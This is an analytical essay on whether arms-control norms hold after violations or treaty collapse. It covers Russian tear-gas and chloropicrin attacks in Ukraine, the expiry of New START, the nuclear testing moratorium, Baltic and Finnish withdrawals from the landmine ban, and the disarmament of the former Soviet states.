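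Russia has been a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, but its forces in Ukraine reportedly use tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches, usually by dropping a grenade from a small drone. A soldier without a mask has to flee under fire or risk suffocating, according to The Star's *Russia breached global chemical weapons ban in Ukraine war, US says* (2024). The gas itself rarely kills. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) cites Ukraine's figures at the time of more than 9,000 attacks and at least three deaths directly from the chemicals, but adds that conventional weapons killed many more soldiers who had broken cover.

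The OPCW has confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS in three reports. In November 2024 it reported CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench (OPCW, 2024). It then found CS in all three of the October 2024 incidents covered by its second report. The third, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (OPCW, 2025), describes an incident near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025. Ukrainian border guards picked up the video signal of an approaching drone and shot at it when it was about 30 metres away. It crashed and burned, and the guards found two gas grenades beside the wreck. Two laboratories independently detected CS in the grenades and in the soil and plants around them.

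None of these reports blamed Russia. The organisation explained that its task "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Russia disputed the second report anyway and questioned how Ukraine had handled the samples.

The evidence for chloropicrin comes from governments that support Ukraine. Chloropicrin is a choking agent used in the First World War that can kill in enclosed spaces, and the convention prohibits any use of it in war. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they had confirmed this, and described the use of both tear gas and chloropicrin as standard practice supported by Russia's military leaders.

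In November 2026 Ukraine sent the convention's members an OPCW-assisted investigation of an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (Meduza, 2026) calls it the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. Ukrainian prosecutors also named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven gas grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that the OPCW checked the Ukrainian investigators' procedures and identified the chemical, but Ukraine alone concluded that Russia was responsible.

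Ukraine now counts more than 14,000 attacks, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. If both of its totals are right, there have been about 300 attacks a month since July 2025.

Russia as a state has faced few consequences for this. When the United States made its accusation in 2024, it announced sanctions on more than 280 people and companies, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* describes their aim as weakening Russia's war effort in general. The consequences were far greater for one officer, General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical defence troops. In December 2024 Ukraine charged him with ordering chemical attacks, and the next day a bomb planted by Ukraine's security service killed him in Moscow.

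On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). That is fewer than a fifth of the convention's members. In the same week, Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with only 46 votes (UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026)). Many states that didn't sign the statement were therefore still unwilling to elect Russia, though their reasons may have had little to do with chemical weapons. Meanwhile, American support for enforcement has weakened. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

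### What denial shows

Price argues that a norm can remain valid while states break it, depending on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. In Syria, both sides denied using gas, and even the Islamic State, which publicised its beheadings, rejected the accusation. Price takes this as proof that nobody wanted to defend gas as a legitimate weapon. He contrasts these denials with the American government's defence of its interrogation methods after 2001, which he thinks other governments were more likely to imitate. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019), he also considered how states had put the ban into practice, and still found no overall trend towards erosion.

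His critics give more weight to what happened to the violators. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that after Ghouta, the threatened strikes did not take place, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign responsibility, and prosecutions looked unlikely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) concludes that the ban is "eroding fast". A government risks very little by denying that it used gas if an ally can veto the inquiry, and it may do so only to avoid sanctions.

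That last objection is weaker than it sounds, since other states threaten sanctions largely because of the norm. Public opinion is similarly ambiguous. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* estimates that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. Some of them privately support using the weapons but fear disapproval, so the norm still affects what they say.

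A more useful test is whether a denial limits what the government can do or puts it at any risk. Assad's denials limited him somewhat, since he could not easily use large amounts of sarin and keep denying it. Ukraine took a risk with its accusations by letting outside laboratories test its samples and publishing the results. Russia has told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin in January and April 2026 (Алешин (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). But according to TASS, Russia has chosen not to ask the organisation for technical help in confirming the alleged use, on the grounds that Ukrainian attacks would endanger the experts. The danger may be real, but Ukraine's front line is dangerous too, and OPCW teams collected evidence from Ukraine without sampling at the front themselves.

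Russia's denials don't seem to restrain its soldiers much either. A Kremlin-backed news channel reported in May 2023 that Russian troops had used tear gas grenades, and investigators of the Illinka attack found footage of a grenade drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. People who publish such footage evidently don't expect their own side to punish them. The norm looks intact in what governments say to one another, which is what Price's argument concerns, but tear gas seems to have become an ordinary weapon in parts of the Russian army.

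This is close to what Chafetz and Pozen call decomposition, although Russia denies the attacks instead of reinterpreting the rule. Governments could keep obeying the ban on nerve agents while ignoring the bans on chlorine and tear gas. Their denials would give little warning of this change, because a government can issue the same denial whether its troops are using tear gas, chloropicrin or sarin.

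Some critics instead complain that the norm draws attention away from victims of other weapons. In *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, Michelle Bentley argues that applying the taboo made the Syrian crisis worse. Price replies that no country had acted before Ghouta, despite about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons, so outrage over gas did not replace some other effort to save people. He appears to be right about that, but a norm can work as intended and still save few people if the government keeps bombing them.

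### Whether others followed

Price wrote in both 2013 and 2017 that there was no "stampede" of governments waiting to copy Syria. The list of suspected users has since grown, though slowly. North Korean agents killed the half-brother of their country's leader with the nerve agent VX in 2017. Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another in 2020. Both men survived. These were assassinations or attempts by states with old chemical programmes, and nothing suggests that either state needed Assad's example. Sudan's case looks more like Syria's. In 2025 the United States accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war the year before, which Sudan denied.

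Copying within a region may be more likely. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* reports that most of the experts consulted thought the taboo there had probably already eroded, and that other countries were likely learning from Syria. The Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq, but it broke so many other norms that its conduct is weak evidence of how governments behave.

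The fact that other governments didn't rush to use chemical weapons is good evidence for the norm only if they were tempted to. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, argues that chemical weapons have been very useful against insurgents, and disagrees with the many people who think governments weren't tempted because gas drifts with the wind and does little to troops with masks. Iraq's campaign against the Kurds supports him. Friends of Europe's *Today's chemical warfare is history repeating itself* describes Kurdish fighters and their leaders fleeing to Turkey and Iran within three days. O'Brien and Stein (2018), in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons*, reject the claim that Assad had no reason to use gas because he was already winning. The day after the chlorine attack on Douma, in Syria, the rebels there agreed to leave, though they were already surrounded and under heavy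 bombardment.

So gas seems to be useful mainly against people who have no protection and can't retaliate in kind. Several governments have fought such enemies since 2013, in Myanmar, Ethiopia and elsewhere, and almost any government can obtain chlorine. None of those wars has produced a record of chemical attacks like Syria's. Low military value therefore doesn't fully explain these governments' restraint, and the norm probably contributed. Price thinks the norm may also partly explain why the weapons perform poorly, as with the unprepared armies of the Second World War.

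Russia's restraint with nerve agents is harder to interpret. Russia has had strong reasons to break the deadlock in Ukraine and knows how to make nerve agents, but nobody has shown that it has used one on the battlefield there. Nerve agents would endanger Russian infantry trying to occupy the trenches, and Western governments warned in 2022 that they would respond to a chemical attack. Both problems are smaller with tear gas, which drones make easy to deliver. If other armies copy Russia, they will probably start with tear gas.

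## Does restraint outlast the treaties that set it down?

The ban on chemical weapons still has a treaty and inspectors, but the limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons have neither. New START, the last treaty that capped those weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. This is the mildest form of institutional collapse, since both states survive and still have their weapons. It can affect what governments say, what they have promised in law, what they could do at short notice, and what they actually do, and so far these have changed at very different speeds.

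### What New START limited

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and own at most 800 missile launchers and bombers in total. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications about their forces.

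Verification of New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own. The State Department later judged with high confidence that Russia had made no large increase in 2024, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. The limits therefore seem to have held, at least roughly, for three years without inspections or data exchanges, but both sides were still legally bound by them.

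### What each side has done since

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, promised that Russia would respect the limits, but only as long as the United States did. American officials called New START a bad deal and wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons.

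Lavrov's promise matches the strategy in the repeated game, so it works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Each side can count the other's silos and submarines fairly well by satellite, but can't easily count the warheads inside a missile. A mistaken estimate could therefore end the arrangement as easily as a real build-up.

The table combines each side's last declared total with estimates from Kristensen and colleagues and from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*:

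| Long-range warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Last total declared under the treaty | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) |
| Estimated on missiles, early 2026 | about 1,370 | about 1,596 |
| Could be added to land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Could realistically be added to submarines | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Available for bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The estimate for Russian missiles is already a little over the limit of 1,550. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia still appears to be below the limit, so the excess probably reflects uncertainty in the estimate. The figures also date from February and March 2026, too early to show much about conduct after the treaty.

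Neither side has visibly added warheads to its missiles on a large scale, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the work would take months for submarines and years for land-based missiles. Bombers are a better test because either government could have loaded them within days or weeks, and there is no public sign that either has. Even this restraint may have little to do with the old limits, because weapons on a bomber are more exposed to accidents and terrorists than weapons in storage.

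Most of the American changes so far are in capability. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to its whole B-52 fleet. Congress funded work to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. Five days after the expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That was probably premature, since the Federation of American Scientists expected the work to take several months or even years. In September, Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) mentioned only the funding.

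New START let each side distribute its warheads as it liked, though Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) describes one warhead per missile as a treaty limit. It points to a March 2026 flight test of a Minuteman III missile with two warheads. The test shows that the United States could add warheads, but this was already clear from 2020 and 2024, when the Air Force flew Minutemen with several dummy warheads.

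The larger American decision, whether to expand the long-range nuclear force, was still open in August. Two senior Pentagon officials who previewed a review of nuclear forces that month wanted more tactical weapons but would not say whether they also wanted more long-range ones. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, conceded in July that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026).

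Official language became friendlier in November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026) reports that they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They agreed on no limits, and China has little reason to accept any because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The declaration repeats a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev used in 1985. Such declarations are poor predictors of conduct, since the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the same formula in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

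### Limits that held without a treaty, and one that did not

No treaty in force capped Washington's or Moscow's long-range nuclear weapons between October 1977 and 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without such a cap. The first agreement had expired, and its successor, SALT II, never took effect because the US Senate would not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both sides largely kept to SALT II's main limits anyway, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The United States deliberately exceeded them in November 1986, when it equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles than SALT II allowed.

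This offers hope that New START's limits will last, but the SALT limits were easy to keep. They were generous enough that both countries added thousands of warheads without exceeding them.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended in August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States flew a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine confirms that Russia has fired the disputed missile there, with conventional warheads.

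In that case, Russia apparently stopped complying before the treaty ended, and the United States changed its conduct within weeks afterward. Both countries wanted the missiles for conventional war and were worried about China or NATO. Neither seems to have an equally urgent use for long-range warheads beyond 1,550. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since states can keep a limit more easily when it forbids something they don't much want.

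### Nuclear testing

Nuclear testing provides a longer-running example of restraint without binding law. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet most of the countries that used to test nuclear weapons stopped in the 1990s.

| Country | Last known explosive test |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1990 |
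| Britain | November 1991 |
| United States | September 1992 |
| France | January 1996 |
| China | July 1996 |
| India | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 |
| North Korea | September 2017 |

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Gorbachev announced a Soviet moratorium in 1991, and the US Congress imposed one the next year, partly in response. The treaty formalized a restraint that had already begun. The United States did not resume testing after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

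*30 years later* (Hall, 2026) includes France among the countries whose moratorium has held since 1992, but France resumed testing in September 1995. It carried out six explosions in the Pacific despite riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine, then stopped for good and dismantled its test site. No cascade of tests by other countries followed, and China, which was already testing, finished its own series six months after France. The French case suggests that a state can openly break a young norm and then help strengthen it, although France had said from the start that this series would be its last.

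The United States had another reason to stop testing. It has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions and has spent decades turning the results into computer models. China has tested only 45 times. If all countries resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States, so American restraint may reflect self-interest as much as a norm. The same reasoning can't explain China's restraint, since China has given up more knowledge by not testing.

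The legal restraint on nuclear testing weakened in November 2023, when Putin signed a bill withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This put Russia in the same legal position as the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia said it would not test unless the United States did. Russia's ability to test had also grown, with new construction at its test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. In September 2024, the site's commander said it was fully ready for tests.

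On 30 October 2025, Trump wrote on social media that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He had given the order to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy is responsible for tests (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, assumed that Trump did not mean nuclear explosions. Trump did not clarify this in a television interview a few days later, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*. Russia's defence minister responded that his country should immediately begin preparing for full-scale tests.

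The word "testing" is ambiguous. The five recognised nuclear powers agree that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. It allows missile tests and experiments that compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction. Trump was announcing nothing new if "equal" meant matching Russia's missile tests, but he was threatening to end the moratorium if it meant matching very small secret explosions.

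The United States has accused Russia and China of carrying out such explosions, which they deny. In February 2026 American officials gave details of an alleged Chinese test at Lop Nur in June 2020 and claimed that China had muffled the shock by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, notes in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring stations and other seismic networks are inconclusive.

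Inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice if the treaty were in force, but until then nobody has a right to send them. This may be the most harmful effect of the treaty's uncertain status. States have refrained from testing without a binding promise, but they have no agreed way to settle whether someone has cheated. The monitoring network already operates but is short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

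No country is publicly known to have carried out an explosive nuclear test since Trump's announcement. Kimball observed in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the treaty. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, was still warning in mid-November that a resumption of testing could set off a "domino effect". American officials have previously estimated that a simple underground test would take six to ten months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two to three years. Thirteen months have passed, so the United States could have carried out a simple test by now if the president had insisted. It is too early to draw conclusions from the absence of a test that would produce useful data.

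### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members often fail to agree on how well it is working. They hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its final document by consensus, so any one government can block it. The 2015 conference failed over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked the document because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

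The next review, in New York in April and May 2026, came less than three months after New START expired. The timing was awkward for the United States and Russia, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Many other members regard that promise as a condition of their own agreement not to build the bomb.

However, final documents are a weak measure of the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. They don't change anyone's legal duties, and no state left the treaty because of the failures to agree on one in 2015 and 2022. A better sign of trouble would be a member that gave notice of withdrawal, expelled inspectors or began to make weapons material. North Korea did all three in 2002 and 2003, although the 2000 review conference had agreed on a final document.

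### Landmines and cluster munitions

States on Russia's borders have gone further than the nuclear powers. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bars its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which kill or maim whoever steps on them, often long after a war has ended. A 2008 convention bans most cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. Russia never joined either treaty and has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine.

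| Country | Treaty it left | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | August 2025 | February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, which the other four had never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly argued for leaving the mine ban, saying that the military threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their soldiers might need every available means of defence. They also promised to keep protecting civilians in war. Finland, which had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, gave similar reasons.

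During 2025 officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to manufacture anti-personnel mines, which Poland had not done for decades. Estonia said it had no plans to acquire any. In February 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that his country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. The governments generally meant to store the mines and lay them only if an attack seemed close, so law and capability have so far changed more than use. This is still a substantial step, because the convention also forbids making and storing mines.

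Ukraine took these steps in a different order. It was a member of the mine ban convention when the United States began supplying it with anti-personnel mines in late 2024. The convention's drafters had tried to prevent members from leaving during a war. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension.

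Two of the conditional view's predictions fit this case fairly well. The first, which follows from Simmons and Jo's argument, is that supporters who face the same threat will abandon a norm at about the same time. Five neighbours of Russia gave notice of withdrawal within two months of one another, and no member outside the region did so that year. The second is that a precise ban will break suddenly. The rule covered all anti-personnel mines, so these governments had no room to reinterpret it.

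The simpler, realist explanation is that these countries kept the ban while they thought invasion unlikely and gave it up when they changed their minds. Russia had never been bound by the treaty, so the imbalance had existed from the start, and only the expected danger was new. But Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for warring parties to use them again. Staying was also a smaller military sacrifice for Norway, whose border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long, than it would have been for Finland, whose border is more than 1,300.

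The five countries at least left lawfully. They gave notice and had to wait six months before doing anything the treaty prohibited, rather than making mines in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or claiming that some new kind of mine fell outside the ban. An exit clause can protect other members' trust in a treaty because they know who is still bound by it, but it also makes abandoning the rule respectable.

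### Whether one loss leads to another

Kimball expects that an American nuclear test would lead others to test and badly damage nonproliferation efforts. The idea of norm clusters suggests the same, since norms that support one another can also fail together. Recent Russian conduct seems to support this. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, withdrew its ratification of the test ban that November, and in 2024 widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons.

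However, the war in Ukraine could explain all three steps without any of them causing the next. Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, has said that Moscow won't discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relations with Washington. When governments quarrel, they may abandon several agreements for the same reason, so the order in which they abandon them is little evidence that one step caused another.

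The end of the treaty limiting missile defences is more informative. The Soviet Union had warned that it might leave the START treaty on long-range weapons if the United States abandoned the missile defence treaty. When the United States withdrew in June 2002, Russia stayed in START. But the next day it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had not yet taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In May 2026 Russia successfully tested the Sarmat, a land-based missile that will probably carry up to ten warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia's nuclear modernisation is partly a response to American missile defences. The end of one treaty therefore contributed to the loss of another, but the effect on weapons took more than twenty years to appear.

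Threats and new weapons may affect other countries faster than the loss of a treaty does. Kristensen and colleagues link Russia's modernisation and nuclear threats to French and British decisions to enlarge their arsenals, though neither country was ever a party to New START. China's build-up also began years before the treaty expired. Public opinion has changed less consistently since the Russian threats.

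No nuclear power is publicly known to have broken the testing moratorium or made a large addition to its deployed long-range warheads since New START expired. This is evidence against the prediction that restraint collapses as soon as the law behind it does, but it is weaker evidence that restraint will last. The United States kept to the SALT II limits for about seven years before exceeding them, and only ten months have passed since New START ended. Without inspections, each side may also take longer to find out if the other has exceeded the limits.

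## What happened when states that held dangerous weapons collapsed?

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 was a harder test than the expiry of New START, when the American and Russian governments both kept control of their weapons. In 1991, the state that owned the world's largest nuclear arsenal disappeared. It left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries, along with a secret biological weapons programme and thousands of scientists whose institutes were running out of money. In autumn 1991, Senator Sam Nunn warned the US Congress of the greatest proliferation of weapons in history. Yet the number of nuclear powers didn't grow, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist or foreign government obtained a Soviet warhead.

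### The warheads outside Russia

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia inherited more than two-thirds of its nuclear arsenal. Ukraine and Kazakhstan still had the third and fourth largest nuclear forces in the world on their soil, according to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history based on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States.

| Country | Long-range missiles (warheads) | Bombers (cruise missiles) | Parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warheads left |
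|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 (1,240) | 44 (about 600) | November 1994 | May 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 (1,040) | 40 (370) | December 1993 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 (81) | none | February 1993 | November 1996 |

Ukraine also had about 2,600 tactical weapons. These worried American officials most because they were easier to steal, but the Soviet army had begun moving them to Russia in the late 1980s, and the last ones had left Ukraine by June 1992.

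Belarus gave up its missiles most willingly. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and its parliament declared in 1990 that it wanted the country to be a nuclear-free zone. Belarus joined the treaty without first asking for money or guarantees. An American negotiator said persuading Belarus was like kicking at an open door. The few members of parliament who objected wanted Russian missiles to stay as a link with Moscow. President Lukashenka briefly took the same view in 1995, when he delayed the removal of the last 18 missiles because he expected Belarus and Russia to unite.

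Kazakhstan had its own nuclear grievance, since the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests there. But its president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, tried to bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a weapon before 1967. Nazarbaev claimed that Kazakhstan was a "temporary" nuclear state because bombs had been exploding there since 1949. The American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that the treaty had no such category. Nazarbaev gave way in May 1992, after signing a defence pact with Russia and while seeking a large investment from the oil company Chevron.

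Ukraine bargained longest. Its independence movement at first wanted to get rid of the weapons because sharing a nuclear force with Russia would keep Ukraine tied to Moscow. As disputes with Russia grew, politicians began to claim that Ukraine owned the warheads and deserved something in return for giving them up. In November 1993 parliament rejected the obligation to join the treaty. Two months later, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States agreed to cover the cost. In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

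### How much the norm explains

The simplest explanation is that none of the three countries could have fired the missiles, because launch authority stayed in Moscow. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance told his government that it couldn't even install a button to block a launch without Russia's agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb* notes that the warheads also needed regular maintenance by Russian factories, and that the missiles were badly suited to deterring Russia because they were designed to reach the United States. Budjeryn's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, in Arms Control Today, adds that only Russia could design and produce warheads.

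Ukraine had one of the Soviet Union's main missile factories, and by mid-1993 soldiers who had sworn loyalty to Ukraine were guarding the warhead stores. With enough time and money, Ukraine could perhaps have built its own deterrent. Hardly anyone in power proposed this. General Volodymyr Tolubko did, but he wanted to run the weapons jointly with Russia to deter the United States, the opposite of what most Ukrainian leaders wanted.

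Budjeryn argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed more to Ukraine's disarmament than scholars have recognised. The treaty allowed only five nuclear powers, so claims to "temporary" nuclear status or to ownership without control had no legal basis. In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would make the country a violator and set a dangerous precedent. In her later book, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn calls the treaty "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge. But the United States also enforced the treaty. It made diplomatic recognition depend on a promise to disarm, and it had great influence over the International Monetary Fund, whose loans Ukraine badly needed.

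Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all lacked control of the weapons and faced the same treaty and the same American pressure. Any of these could explain why all three disarmed, but none can explain why Ukraine took so much longer than Belarus. Comparing the three countries also can't separate the treaty's influence from that of the government enforcing it. What each country demanded in return for disarming roughly matched how much it feared Russia. American alarm also persuaded some leaders that the weapons were worth keeping for a while.

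The security promises probably mattered least to Ukraine's safety. Its leaders knew the promises were weak and wrote into the accession law that an attack by a nuclear state would count as "extraordinary circumstances", the treaty's grounds for withdrawal. But they did give the president an argument to use in parliament. Russia broke the promises in 2014 and again in 2022, which will make it harder to persuade another country to accept such a bargain. Belarus removed its nuclear-free commitment from its constitution in 2022, and Russia announced the next year that it had stationed tactical nuclear weapons there. The dislike of nuclear weapons that followed Chernobyl did not prevent this, although by then Belarus was a dictatorship that depended heavily on Moscow.

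The Soviet collapse was also incomplete. The missile forces kept a single chain of command, the treaty stayed in force, and a rich foreign government was willing to pay for disarmament.

### Buying security

In November 1991 Congress authorised up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, under a law that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that annual spending on this and related programmes had reached about $1.65 billion by 2013, by which time they covered countries on several continents. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), the former Soviet states had by then deactivated 7,616 of the 13,300 warheads in the scorecard's 1994 baseline and destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines.

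These totals overstate what the money achieved, because arms treaties already required many of the cuts and Russia couldn't afford to keep all of its old weapons. They also count what was destroyed, although the original fear was that weapons and materials would be stolen. The programme's work on guarding them is more relevant to that fear but harder to assess. Russia let Americans upgrade security at many sites but kept them out of others, including much of its nuclear weapons complex, so the United States never knew how well Russia protected the material there. Most of this cooperation ended after the main agreement expired in June 2013.

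The largest payment came through a commercial deal in which the United States bought about 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted into reactor fuel, for some $17 billion from 1993 to 2013. The deal gave a nearly bankrupt government a financial reason, unrelated to norms, to guard its uranium. In a smaller operation in 1994, Americans secretly flew roughly half a tonne of highly enriched uranium out of a factory in Kazakhstan.

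Western governments also paid the scientists. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded by the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States, gave grants for civilian research to teams that included weapons experts. By December 2007 it had committed $785.2 million to projects with 69,218 participants. That is only about $11,300 per participant over nearly 14 years, but it was a substantial amount when Russian salaries were very low.

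It is less clear whether the money reached the right people. The US Energy Department ran a separate programme for weapons scientists. In December 2007 GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, concluded that the programme had paid many scientists who claimed no experience with such weapons, more than half of the 6,450 in its sample, according to Bellona (2008). Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, FEDweek reported. Grants that kept scientists from leaving for Iran may therefore also have helped Russian weapons laboratories survive.

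### Would the scientists have sold their skills?

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and by 1999 the number of researchers had dropped to about half its Soviet level. Between November 2002 and January 2003, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Their survey comes close to measuring professional norms after an institution fails. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that one-fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea).

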